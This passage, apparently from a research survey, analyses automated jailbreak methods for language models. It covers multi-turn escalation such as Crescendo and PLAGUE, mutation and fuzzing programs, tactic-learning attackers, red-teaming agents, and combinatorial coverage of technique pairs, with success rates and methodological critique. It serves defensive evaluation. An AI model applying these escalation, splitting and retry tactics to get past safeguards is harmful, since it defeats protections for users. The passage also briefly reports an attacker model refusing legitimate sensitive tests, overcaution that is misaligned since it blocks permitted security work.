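Without software, a tester has to encode each request by hand and perhaps decode the reply, and one mistake can make a vulnerable model look safe. A script removes most of that work. Zhu and colleagues applied all 28 jailbreaks using templates, with an encoding step for the ciphers, and didn't need a language model to write anything. A script can apply every encoding a team knows to every request on its list, and it can use translation as one step in a longer chain. Combining translation and obfuscation by hand takes more care. The contributors to ROK-FORTRESS had to remove the obfuscation from a prompt, translate it into Korean, and then put the obfuscation back.

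None of these studies compared similar testers with and without such help, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from a lack of skills or tools. That lack also does not explain every omission, because the obfuscation that held up best against the defenses in *JailbreakRadar* replaced words with synonyms, which a monolingual tester could at least attempt without software.

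## Multi-turn attacks

A multi-turn attack spreads a request across several messages, each of which can look acceptable because none contains the full request. A tester who translates or encodes a request can send it in one message.

### How a conversation gets past a refusal

Suppose again that a model must not reveal how a film ends. A tester asks about the heroine, then about the danger she faces in the last act, and then whether she gets out of it. The final message names no film and mentions no ending, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has nothing to block. The model can recognize the request only by connecting it with the earlier messages. By then the model has written several paragraphs about the last act, and one more sentence is an easy continuation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *MT-JailBench* that many safeguards are most reliable when a single message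 states the harmful aim openly.

The model's own earlier answers also make a refusal less likely. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced Crescendo, an attack that opens with a general question and keeps asking for a little more, referring back to the model's replies. In a short example, they got Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word by asking first about swearing in general, then about the word, and then for the paragraph. They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply began with "Sure" instead of "I", because this model usually opened its refusals with "I".

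| Earlier messages | How the final request referred to the word | Estimated compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions | By a pronoun | 99.9% |
| Second question only | By a pronoun | 17.3% |
| Both questions | Explicitly | Under 1% |

Leaving out the most innocent message made the attack far weaker. Mentioning the word explicitly, instead of referring to the model's own text, almost always made the attack fail. When the researchers deleted the most influential sentences from the model's previous answer, compliance still rose as the rest of the answer accumulated. So the effect probably came from the text as a whole, at least in this one example on an older model.

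### Escalating, splitting and retrying

Crescendo works by gradual escalation. Russinovich and colleagues compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. Meincke and colleagues tested much the same principle under the name "commitment".

An attacker can instead split the task into harmless questions and combine the answers. In the film example, the tester could ask separately where each character is in the final scene. No single answer reveals the ending, so a judge that reads only the last one may record the attack as failed even though the tester has learned the ending. Zhang and colleagues note a similar problem with escalation, where a model may refuse the last request after supplying useful information in earlier turns.

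An attacker can also retry after a refusal by deleting the refused message, rewording it and sending it from the same point in the conversation. The refusal is no longer in the target's context, but the attacker still knows which wording failed. This gives the attacker more attempts without making the conversation longer.

### From Crescendo to PLAGUE

Russinovich and colleagues automated Crescendo by having GPT-4 read each reply and write the next message, for up to ten rounds. GPT-4 was also the target and the judge. They ran the attack ten times on each of 50 harmful requests. It succeeded in 56.2% of attempts, and at least once for 98% of the requests.

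Later programs added planning and memory. *PLAGUE* (Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar, 2026) divides an attack into three phases. An attacker model first drafts a plan, using examples of plans that worked before. It then works through the early steps by asking questions that look benign. Finally, it tries the real request repeatedly while keeping the conversation so far. Another model scores each reply and suggests what to change.

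The preprint *PLAGUE* (2025) compares this program with four others on 200 harmful requests. Each attack could call the target at most six times, and the better of two attacks counted. The table shows the share of requests for which an attack succeeded, according to a yes-or-no judge. AutoDAN-Turbo is a single-turn program that also learns from its past successes, while the other four hold conversations.

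| Program | o3 | o1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 23.0% | 61.5% | 13.9% | 88.0% | 85.4% |
| ActorBreaker | 31.8% | 26.0% | 21.7% | 32.2% | 39.8% |
| GOAT | 44.5% | 66.8% | 14.2% | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Crescendo | 31.3% | 68.0% | 35.2% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| PLAGUE | 66.2% | 82.5% | 46.7% | 94.5% | 94.2% |

The paper's headline figures are higher, at 81.4% for o3 and 67.3% for Opus 4.1, but they are average scores on StrongREJECT, a scale that gives partial credit for partly harmful answers, not attack success rates. The Opus 4.1 figure also comes from a variant that uses Crescendo for the last phase. The standard version, which uses GOAT, succeeded on 31.8% of requests, fewer than Crescendo alone.

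Bhuiya and colleagues also added their components to GOAT one at a time. Letting GOAT delete a refused message and try again raised its success on Opus 4.1 from 14.2% to 24.8%, but on o3 only from 44.5% to 47.0%. Adding feedback on each reply then helped more on o3, raising success to 59.0%. Results on o3 leveled off at six turns. In longer conversations, the attacker model tended to lose the context of earlier turns and drift from its goal.

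### After the first success

*Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that has been jailbroken once will go on to answer other harmful questions. It attacks 15 models with four automated single-message methods, then continues the conversation. Most of the models are open, and all are now old.

When asked a follow-up question about a harmful answer they had just given, the models gave another harmful answer 53% to 65% of the time on average, depending on the attack. Claude 3 Sonnet did so only 10% to 18% of the time. The researchers could ask these questions only where the safeguards had already failed once, so the rates do not show that the first jailbreak weakened the models.

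Yang and colleagues also followed each opening attack with unrelated, undisguised harmful requests. On average, 20% to 29% of these succeeded. About 9% to 12% of the requests failed as openers but succeeded as follow-ups, which the researchers call a "free lunch". But they tried each request as a follow-up about ten times, and even a request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. When they used 200 follow-ups per opener instead of ten, the gain nearly doubled on the two models they tested. More tries should increase the gain even if the first jailbreak has no lasting effect.

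### Turns or tries

The same confound affects most claims about multi-turn attacks. Ten independent tries with a 10% chance each will succeed at least once about 65% of the time, because

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A ten-message conversation that succeeds 65% of the time may therefore be no better than sending ten unrelated messages.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success over five turns against 35% for a single turn, and suggests that extended conversations weaken a model's defenses. Repetition alone could also explain the increase. Five independent tries at 35% would give 88% if all requests were equally difficult, but only 35% if the same requests always succeeded and the rest never did. *Tempest* (2025), which explores several branches of a conversation in parallel, reports 41% with one branch and 97% with five. Five independent tries at 41% could give at most 93%, so the search may have added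 a little, but most of the gain could have come from having more chances.

Multi-turn programs often have extra attempts built in. *TRACE* (2026) describes protocols that allow three or even six attempts per request, each with several turns. Zhang and colleagues measured how much such allowances matter by running five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 interactions each and then with at most ten and no restarts. They also checked what happened when three judges had to agree on a success instead of only the attack's own judge. These are the results on GPT-5:

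| Attack | 50 interactions, own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | 50 interactions, three judges | 10 interactions, three judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

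Chain of Attack falls from first place to third, and Crescendo rises from last to second. Much of the apparent benefit of better conversation came from more searching or a lenient judge. But all five attacks use several turns, so the table cannot show whether using several turns works better than using one.

PLAGUE's comparison with AutoDAN-Turbo comes closer, since their budgets were similar. On DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which were easy to break with single messages, AutoDAN-Turbo did better than Crescendo and ActorBreaker. On o3 and Opus 4.1, all the multi-turn programs did better than AutoDAN-Turbo, although GOAT's lead on Opus 4.1 was negligible.

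*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen et al., 2026) found a similar pattern on three small open models. The single-turn attack AutoDAN-Turbo had a higher average success rate (40.9%) than the multi-turn attacks ActorAttack (36.6%) and Crescendo (28.7%). But on gpt-oss-20b, the most resistant of the three models, single-turn attacks succeeded on only 2% to 5.5% of requests, compared with 27% to 41% for ActorAttack. On one request set, AutoDAN-Turbo would have needed about 14 independent runs to match ActorAttack, or more if some requests were harder than others.

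Conversations probably help against models that resist single messages well, but this isn't proven because the programs also differ in their strategies and in how they use feedback. A cleaner test would give one attacker the same feedback and number of messages in every run, but clear the target's memory before each message in half of the runs.

Another way to test whether turns matter is to put the content of a multi-turn attack into a single prompt. *One-Shot is Enough* (2025) does this with human-written multi-turn jailbreaks and reports that they remain as effective or become more so. This suggests that the content often matters more than the turns, though a person may still need the conversation to discover what content works. However, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that identical content could succeed or fail depending on its structure, and that protection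 against single-turn attacks did not guarantee protection against multi-turn ones, or the reverse.

He and colleagues also took successful conversations, removed one earlier exchange at a time and had the target answer the final message again. The attack failed in 47.1% of cases. This figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of exchanges that were necessary, because models do not always give the same answer twice. If an intact conversation would succeed on only 70% of repeats, removing a useless exchange would still appear to break it 30% of the time. The test can also miss exchanges that matter, since two that serve the same purpose will each look unnecessary while the other remains.

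### Why conversations are hard to cover

An attacker can use any of the other four families at any turn, so the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the length of the conversation. If each message is either plain or uses one of the four families, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences for a five-message conversation and nearly 10 million for a ten-message one. If each family contains ten techniques, there are about 116 million for a five-message conversation. Many of these sequences would expose the same weakness, so there are far fewer distinct vulnerabilities than sequences, but a tester cannot know in advance which sequences are redundant.

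The order of the messages matters too. He et al. found that successful conversations usually began with safe messages and became more harmful later. Failed ones often revealed the aim too early or never reached it. After an early refusal, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. A tester who is too direct in the second message may therefore wrongly conclude that gradual escalation does not work on the model.

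Programs may not need a long list of strategies to search this space. Zhang and colleagues compared repeated runs of Crescendo's single strategy, with some randomness in the wording, against X-Teaming runs that each used a different strategy. Crescendo succeeded sooner, and the two eventually reached similar success rates, but the comparison did not measure coverage.

Benchmarks made of single prompts miss failures that appear only after several turns. Adding fixed conversations helps somewhat. For *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) had a model write five increasingly malicious messages before seeing any replies. These scripts succeeded 31.5% to 85% of the time on three models, according to the researchers' own automated judges. But a script cannot adapt to an unexpected answer. Under the strictest conditions that Zhang and colleagues tested, the two most successful attacks on every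 model were Crescendo and X-Teaming, the only two that generate each message after receiving the previous reply.

Fixed conversations also go out of date. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a 2024 test of whether models wrongly admit to a mistake when a user challenges a correct answer. Models released within a year had nearly perfect scores, but a program that learned from the target model's replies could still make newer models fail, with an average success rate of 45% after a few thousand queries. Existing multi-turn jailbreak benchmarks, including the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset, are also fixed, so a good score on one may mean only that the model no longer fails in those particular conversations. *MultiBreak* also describes these benchmarks as small or heavily reliant on templates.

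## How mutation programs generate attacks

A mutation program keeps rewriting its attacks, unlike a fixed benchmark. It alters an existing prompt, tests the result on the target and uses the outcome to choose the next change.

In each round, the program chooses a seed, applies a mutator to it, sends the new prompt to the target model, has a judge score the reply, and keeps or discards the prompt. The prompts it keeps can serve as seeds in later rounds. Suppose a seed asks the model to play a cinema usher who gives away the endings of films. A mutator might turn the usher into a film critic. If the critic version gets a fuller answer, the program keeps that prompt, and a mutator may translate it into Welsh in a later round.

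The rules at each step determine which attacks the program tries. If it always picks the most successful seed, it will produce many variants of one attack. If it keeps only successes, it will throw away failed prompts that needed one more change. Some programs instead use rewards to train an attacker model, which can make the model's attacks increasingly alike.

### Fuzzing human-written templates

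Fuzzing is a way of testing software by feeding it random or semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to jailbreaks. Its starting inputs, or seeds, were 77 human-written templates, each with a slot for a harmful question. The templates appear to come from the 78 ChatGPT jailbreaks that Liu and colleagues classified, 76 of which used pretending. If so, at least 75 of the 77 seeds use pretending.

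In each round, ChatGPT rewrites a template with one of five mutators. "Generate" writes a new scenario in a similar style, "crossover" merges two templates, "expand" adds text at the start, "shorten" condenses the template, and "rephrase" rewords it. The program then puts test questions into the new template and sends them to the target. It keeps the template if at least one question gets a harmful answer.

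Choosing seeds involves a trade-off between templates that have worked well and templates that the program has hardly tried. One common rule, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the template with the highest value of

r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is how often the program has chosen it, N is the total number of rounds and c sets the weight on exploration. Say that c is 0.5 and that 100 rounds have passed. Template A has averaged 0.6 over 50 uses and template B has averaged 0.3 over five. A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.92, so the program tries B. If B's average stays at 0.3, A takes the lead again after three more uses of B.

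Yu and colleagues found that UCB could still spend too long on the descendants of one early success. Their own rule arranges the templates in a family tree and searches down from the original seeds. It sometimes stops partway to mutate an older template, and it reduces the reward for successes far down the tree.

The table shows the share of 100 questions that Llama 2 7B Chat answered harmfully, first with the best template and then with at least one of the best five.

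| Version | Best template | Best five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written templates, unchanged | 20% | 47% |
| All mutators, seeds chosen at random | 37% | 55% |
| All mutators, seeds taken in turn | 29% | 59% |
| All mutators, UCB | 55% | 81% |
| All mutators, tree search | 60% | 87% |
| Crossover only, tree search | 47% | 72% |
| Generate only, tree search | 37% | 55% |

Part of the gain over the 77 human-written templates comes from trying more templates, since the budget of 50,000 queries allowed 500 new ones. But the rules for choosing seeds had equal budgets, so the differences between their results are better evidence that the choice of seed matters.

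Mutation could also turn failed attacks into successful ones. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 47 of the human-written templates failed on all 100 questions. When the program started from only those 47, its best five new templates succeeded on 93% of the questions.

The program changes the template but never the question inside it, so it cannot translate or encode the harmful request. The researchers also converted multi-turn templates into single messages. As a result, the program mainly covers two of the five jailbreak families, roleplay and emotional manipulation.

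Software fuzzers explore well partly because they keep any input that reaches an unexplored part of the program, even if nothing crashes. GPTFuzzer keeps only templates that succeed, whether or not they work in a new way. Yu and colleagues compared how widely the templates' family trees branched but did not score the diversity of the attacks. They acknowledge that the new templates often share expressions or structures, and that finding new attack patterns is difficult.

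### An archive with one cell per kind of attack

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that keeps its prompts varied by storing them in a grid called an archive. One axis lists ten risk categories, such as fraud, and the other lists ten attack styles, such as roleplay or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The program compares a new prompt only with the one already in its cell, so a very successful roleplay prompt cannot replace a weaker one that uses misspelling.

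In each round, the program picks a stored prompt at random, then picks a destination cell, favoring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the destination's risk category and then its style. A filter discards the new prompt if it shares too much wording with the original. If the destination cell is empty, the program stores the new prompt there. Otherwise, a judge model compares the target's replies to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe reply.

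A small archive for film spoilers might have five attack styles and four types of request, for 20 cells. It starts with one prompt, in which a cinema usher gets the model to drop a vague hint about the ending. Four mutations follow:

1. The program rewrites the usher prompt for the translation and villain cell. The model refuses to answer in Welsh, but the cell was empty, so the prompt stays.
2. It rewrites the Welsh prompt for emotional pressure and villain. The user is now too anxious to watch without knowing who the villain is, and the model names him.
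3. It rewrites the anxious prompt for roleplay and ending. The anxious user asks an usher, who gives away the whole ending, so this prompt replaces the original one.
4. It rewrites that prompt for roleplay and twist but changes only one word, so the filter discards it.

| Style | Ending | Villain | Twist | Cameo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roleplay | Works | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Emotional pressure | Empty | Works | Empty | Empty |
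| Claimed authority | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Misspelling | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Translation | Empty | Fails | Empty | Empty |

Three of the 20 cells now hold a prompt (15%), and two hold a working one (10%). The prompt in the top left cell uses both a persona and emotional pressure, but the archive records it only as roleplay. Giving every pair of styles its own row would add ten rows, or 40 cells. Attacks spread over several messages have no row and questions about the film's budget have no column, so the archive would provide no evidence about either even if all 20 cells held working attacks.

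Labels can also be wrong, because the program files each prompt under the style the mutator was told to use, without a classifier to check that the prompt uses it. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this approach partly because such classifiers make mistakes, and partly because choosing the category first keeps the mutator from missing whole categories.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct worked. The main diversity measure was self-BLEU, which ranges from 0 when the prompts in a collection share no wording to 1 when they are identical. Removing the wording filter raised self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79 and the success rate to 99%, because the program reused effective prompts in several cells. An archive can therefore appear to cover every category even when it is full of near-copies.

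The choice of judge made a large difference when Rainbow Teaming was compared with PAIR, a program that refines prompts for one request at a time. With the same attacker model for both programs and the best of four replies counted for each prompt, Llama Guard classified 66 Rainbow Teaming prompts as successful, covering 41 of 100 requests, and 14 PAIR prompts, covering 11 requests. A different classifier found eight successes for Rainbow Teaming and one for PAIR. Rainbow Teaming's prompts overlapped less in wording, with a self-BLEU of 0.51 against PAIR's 0.74.

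One prompt per cell is also a small sample of what the cell could contain. After Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on prompts from 12 archives, the success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the program again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked, so the model still had weaknesses within the same categories.

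*RainbowPlus* (2025) partly addresses this problem by letting each cell hold several prompts. It still uses risk category and attack style as its axes, so an attack that fits neither list has no cell of its own.

### Tactics from real users

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) takes its techniques from logs of conversations between people and language models. Unlike red-teamers, these users had no instructions to break the system. The researchers selected single-turn conversations that a moderation tool had flagged, then kept only the prompts that drew harmful replies from a model with light safety training, which left about 16,850.

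The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the whole set for these tactics and any new ones. It found 105,438 examples, which software grouped into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of their definitions. The newly described tactics include wrapping a harmful request in humor and blaming the model for not complying. Blaming the model resembles the guilt appeals that were missing from the list of 40 persuasion techniques.

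The selection probably missed some techniques. It excluded multi-turn attacks by design. It may also have missed heavily encoded requests. A moderation tool might not flag text it cannot decode, and the filtering model, with only seven billion parameters, may have been unable to answer such requests.

To generate an attack, the program draws several tactics at random and prompts an attacker model to rewrite a harmful request using them. Two classifiers discard attacks that have drifted off topic or become too harmless, and the program tries again. Past successes do not affect the draw, so a tactic that has worked 50 times is no more likely to be chosen than one that has always failed.

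The researchers measured diversity by how many different successful attacks the program could find for the same request. They counted attacks as different if a model that converts sentences into numbers rated their similarity below 0.75. For each of 159 requests, they checked whether 30 attempts produced at least one, two, three, four or five different successes, and averaged the five success rates. A program that finds one success for every request but never a second would score

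(100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20%.

AutoDAN, which evolves human-written prompts, scored between 19% and 20% on the four open models tested. On GPT-4, WildTeaming scored 60.1% and PAIR scored 44.9%, although the two programs were almost equally good at finding a single success (79.9% and 78.6%).

WildTeaming's successful attacks on GPT-4 also used 39 clusters of tactics, compared with 29 for PAIR. But the average similarity among successful attacks was nearly the same, at 0.530 for WildTeaming and 0.538 for PAIR. That average compares attacks on different requests, so it probably depends more on the topics than on the tactics. The similarity threshold has a different weakness, because two attacks that use the same tactic can count as distinct if their wording differs enough.

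WildTeaming's 5,688 clusters represent fewer than 5,688 separate ways of attacking a model. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) used software to reduce 1,000 WildTeaming attacks to 20 recurring features. It then generated new attacks, each from four random features, and compared them with attacks that each used four tactics from WildTeaming's 500 largest clusters. On the same five-success measure, the attacks built from the 20 features did slightly better on GPT-4o (49.4% against 45.9%) and Llama 3.1 8B (20.9% against 18.2%), but worse on Gemini 1.5 Flash (60.6% against 71.2%), possibly because the reduction had removed rare tactics.

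This suggests that many of the clusters are redundant. But both sets of attacks came from the same small attacker model, Mistral 7B. If that model cannot turn subtle differences between tactics into different prompts, a longer list would seem to add little even if a stronger attacker could use it.

### Learning which pairings succeed

Random sampling tries many combinations that are unlikely to work. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced random sampling with a method that learns from earlier results. They used 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming's dataset, which allow about 672 million pairings of one request with one tactic and more than 8 trillion combinations of one request with two tactics.

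In each round, the program draws 500 random combinations. A small neural network predicts how likely each is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centered on the prediction, with a spread set by the uncertainty, and chooses the combination with the highest score. After the attacker model writes the prompt and the judge scores the target's reply, the network updates its predictions. The network represents texts with similar meanings by similar numbers, so one result also changes its predictions for related combinations.

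The random draw gives uncertain combinations a chance. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for one combination with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.3 for another with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second gets the higher score about a quarter of the time. Narrower curves would make the program favor what has already worked, while wider ones would make it explore more. Once a combination succeeds, the program cannot choose that exact combination again.

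Zymet and colleagues compared an exploratory setting and an aggressive one with WildTeaming's random sampling. They made 10,000 attempts with each on Llama 3 70B, using one tactic per attack. Attack similarity is averaged over pairs of successful attacks, and lower values mean more variety.

| Measure | Random sampling | Exploratory | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASR by attempts | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
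| Different requests that succeeded | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics that succeeded | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Attack similarity | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The exploratory setting found more successful attacks without making them more alike. The aggressive setting found nearly three times as many as the exploratory one, an average of about four per request, but they were more similar to each other. Its count of different tactics is high partly because it had so many successes. The researchers grouped the exploratory setting's successful tactics by meaning and found only nine families, including roleplay, fictional framing and obfuscation.

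After training on Mistral 7B, the network's aggressive setting succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama 3 70B without further training, nearly three times the rate of random sampling. The researchers tested only three open models, all from 2023 and 2024. They also left out one of WildTeaming's two classifiers because it was unavailable, which may have lowered the success rates of both methods.

The program also had up to 150 attempts at each of 400 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. It succeeded on 93.4% of the requests with Llama 3 70B, compared with 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 24.4% for Rainbow Teaming. The figures for the other two programs came from an earlier paper, and Rainbow Teaming is better suited to broad exploration than to searching for a particular harmful answer.

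### What the programs inherit from people

All four programs depend on human work, even though language models write the new prompts.

| Program | Made by people | Made by models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTFuzzer | Seed templates and types of mutation | Altered and merged templates |
| Rainbow Teaming | Risk categories, attack styles and example rewrites for each style | First prompts and later rewrites |
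| WildTeaming | Users' jailbreaks and 35 tactic definitions | The longer tactic list and the attacks |
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | The jailbreaks behind WildTeaming's tactics | Predictions of what will succeed and the attacks |

The origin of the requests is less clear. Zymet and colleagues describe both the requests and the tactics as crowdsourced from the internet, but *WILDTEAMING at Scale* calls the dataset synthetic. If a model wrote the requests, their range may reflect what that model tends to generate more than what people ask for.

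What each program inherits limits it in a different way. GPTFuzzer starts from the personas and pretexts that people chose to share, so it can reproduce their preference for pretending. Rainbow Teaming uses no human-written seed prompts in its safety tests, but it looks only for techniques that fit its style list. WildTeaming has a much longer list, but a tactic that no user tried in the selected conversations can get onto that list only if GPT-4 misreads a prompt.

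These programs mostly recombine known techniques. An anxious user questioning a Welsh-speaking usher may be a combination nobody has tried, but each part is familiar. To invent a technique, a program would have to find a new way past the model's safeguards, as the first person to hide a request in a cipher did. Someone who later gave the same cipher to a fictional spy was recombining.

When a language model does the rewriting, it can be hard to tell whether an attack uses a known technique or a new one. An attacker model might add a trick that nobody requested, and the attack might work because of it. Rainbow Teaming would file the prompt under an existing style, and Adaptive Instruction Composition would attribute the success to the tactic it had supplied. Someone would have to read the successful prompts to notice the new trick.

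Programs that learn tactics from scratch are freer to invent new ones. Zymet and colleagues see this as a strength of AutoDAN-Turbo, which may find tactics new to red-teaming, but they note that such searches have produced only a few dozen new tactics over many trials. For a red team whose members mostly repeat personas, recombination could still reach neglected attacks faster, since others have already listed many of the techniques the team is missing.

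### Agents that choose and apply transforms

Red-teaming agents leave much of the choice of techniques to a language model. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent with more than 45 attack methods and 450 transforms, which are mutators such as translation, encoding or adding a persona. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses attacks, combines transforms, runs the attacks and reports the results. The person can then ask for changes, such as adding personas or running more attacks where the target partly complied.

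All three researchers work at Dreadnode, the security company that develops the software, so they have an interest in showing that it works well. Their main evidence is a test on Llama Scout in which one operator ran 674 attacks in about three hours, with an ASR of about 85%. According to Help Net Security, the test covered 68 goals with three attack methods and five transforms. It used less than 7% of the catalogue's attack methods and about 1% of its transforms. A complete assessment would take days.

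*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes another agent, DTAP-RED, which attacks AI agents with a set of attack skills. No single skill dominated its results, so an agent that settled on one skill would probably miss successful attacks.

An agent can also leave gaps in coverage. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the underlying model sometimes refuses to set up legitimate tests, especially on sensitive topics such as self-harm, because it treats the operator's goal as harmful. The Llama Scout test avoided this problem by using Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge, but any error in how Kimi judges harm could then affect both the attacks and their scores.

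## What happens when techniques are combined

Nobody can try every combination of jailbreak techniques, which is one reason programs such as WildTeaming draw a few at random. The five families alone give 10 pairs and 26 combinations of two or more, or 320 if their order matters. Each family also contains many techniques. If a tester has four variants of each family, such as four personas or four languages, and can also leave a family out, then each family has five settings and there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to set all five.

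### Covering every pair in 25 tests

Software testers face the same problem when a program has many options that could interact. One solution is a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every combination of settings for any two options. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) explains how to generate such lists.

For the five families, 25 well-chosen tests are enough. Number the families from 0 to 4, and number each family's settings from 0 to 4, with 0 meaning that the tester leaves the family out. Then pick two numbers a and b from 0 to 4 and give family t the setting

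a + bt,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. With a = 1 and b = 2, the five families get settings 1, 3, 0, 2 and 4, so this test uses every family except the third. There are 25 choices of a and b. Two points determine a straight line, and for the same reason any two settings for any two families appear together in exactly one test. Fewer tests cannot work, because two families alone have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of settings. Adding a third number, c, and using a + bt + ct² covers every triple in 125 tests.

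Testing every pair of factor values catches many faults in conventional software. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, an analysis of thousands of failures showed that one factor or two together caused most of them, and that interactions of three or more caused progressively fewer. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* adds that no known failure has involved more than six. We cannot assume that jailbreaks follow the same pattern, and some of the strongest early jailbreaks combined more than three techniques.

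The guarantee also depends on how testers define the settings, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out in work on models that answer questions about images. A team that records only whether each family is present can cover every pair in six tests. But if it always translates into Welsh, it learns nothing about combinations with other languages.

### Why the guarantee is weaker for jailbreaks

The 25 tests include every pair of settings, but none combines only two families. One test is a plain request, 20 combine four families, and four combine all five. So a persona and a Welsh translation appear together only with at least two other techniques, any of which could make the attack fail.

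One technique can mask the others. Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless request under the roleplay attacks that Wei and colleagues tried in 2023. On a model like that, all 20 tests that include roleplay would fail, whatever else they contained. Of the 150 pairs of settings among the other four families, 120 would lose their only useful test.

Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, whereas a conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input. If a combination works 20% of the time, a tester needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, or 350 attempts to run the whole array 14 times for one request. Much lower success rates can matter too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested a defense on Gemma 2 9B that stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, but 12 of 100 harmful requests still succeeded at least once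 when each was tried 100 times.

A covering array also ignores the order in which techniques are applied. Suppose a tester misspells a question about a film's ending and then has software translate it into Welsh. The software may correct the misspellings, so the model receives ordinary Welsh. If the tester translates the question first and then misspells the translation, the model receives misspelled Welsh. A log might record both attempts as translation plus obfuscation, even if only the second prompt contains both.

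The results are also harder to interpret. Kuhn and colleagues discuss using formal models of a program to work out the correct output for each test, but red teams rely on judges that make mistakes. When a test that combines four families succeeds, the team still has to find out which of them mattered. NIST calls this fault localization and lists it as a separate area of research.

### Beating the parts

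An untried combination matters only if it works where its parts fail. If a persona alone gets the model to reveal the film's ending, trying the same persona in Welsh would mostly confirm a weakness the team already knows about. After the developer blocks the English persona, the Welsh test could reveal something new, because that version might still work.

A higher ASR does not prove that a combination reaches anything new. Suppose that out of 100 requests, a persona succeeds on 20, translation succeeds on 15 and the two together succeed on 30. The pair beats both parts, but all 30 requests could be ones that the persona or the translation had already broken. If the pair succeeds on 50, at least 15 of them must be new, because

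50 − 20 − 15 = 15.

Wei and colleagues' results from 2023 allow the same calculation. They tried several techniques separately and together on 32 harmful requests, with these success rates:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Rules that discourage refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Common text encoding | 34% | 38% |
| All three together | 56% | 66% |
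| All three, plus a restricted writing style | 69% | 84% |
| All four, plus website content and format rules | 94% | 81% |

On Claude v1.3, the three techniques succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 requests when used separately and on 21 when combined, so at least four requests succeeded only with the combination. On GPT-4, the separate techniques succeeded on 7, 8 and 11 requests and the combination on 18, so every request that succeeded with the combination may also have succeeded with one of the techniques alone. If the techniques' successes on GPT-4 were independent, trying each one separately would succeed on about 61% of requests, slightly more than the combination did.

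The encoding attack was itself a combination, since it encoded the request and asked for an encoded reply. On GPT-4, the combination succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 9% for encoding only the request and 6% for encoding only the reply. At least six of the 32 requests succeeded only with the combination. On Claude v1.3, the two parts alone succeeded 0% and 3% of the time, and at least 11 requests succeeded only with the combination.

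Adding more techniques did not always help. The last additions in the table raised the number of successful requests by eight on GPT-4 but lowered it by one on Claude v1.3. On a larger set of 317 requests, they raised GPT-4's rate from 86% to 93%, while Claude's fell from 89% to 87%, a drop that could be due to chance. The combinations also failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, because a combined attack fails if the target cannot read even one part of it.

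### Chains of two mutators

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested pairs much more systematically in *Compositional Jailbreaking*. They built 12 mutators, each a language model instructed to rewrite a request in one particular way, and applied them in every ordered pair. This gave 12 × 11 = 132 chains, in each of which the second mutator rewrote the first one's output.

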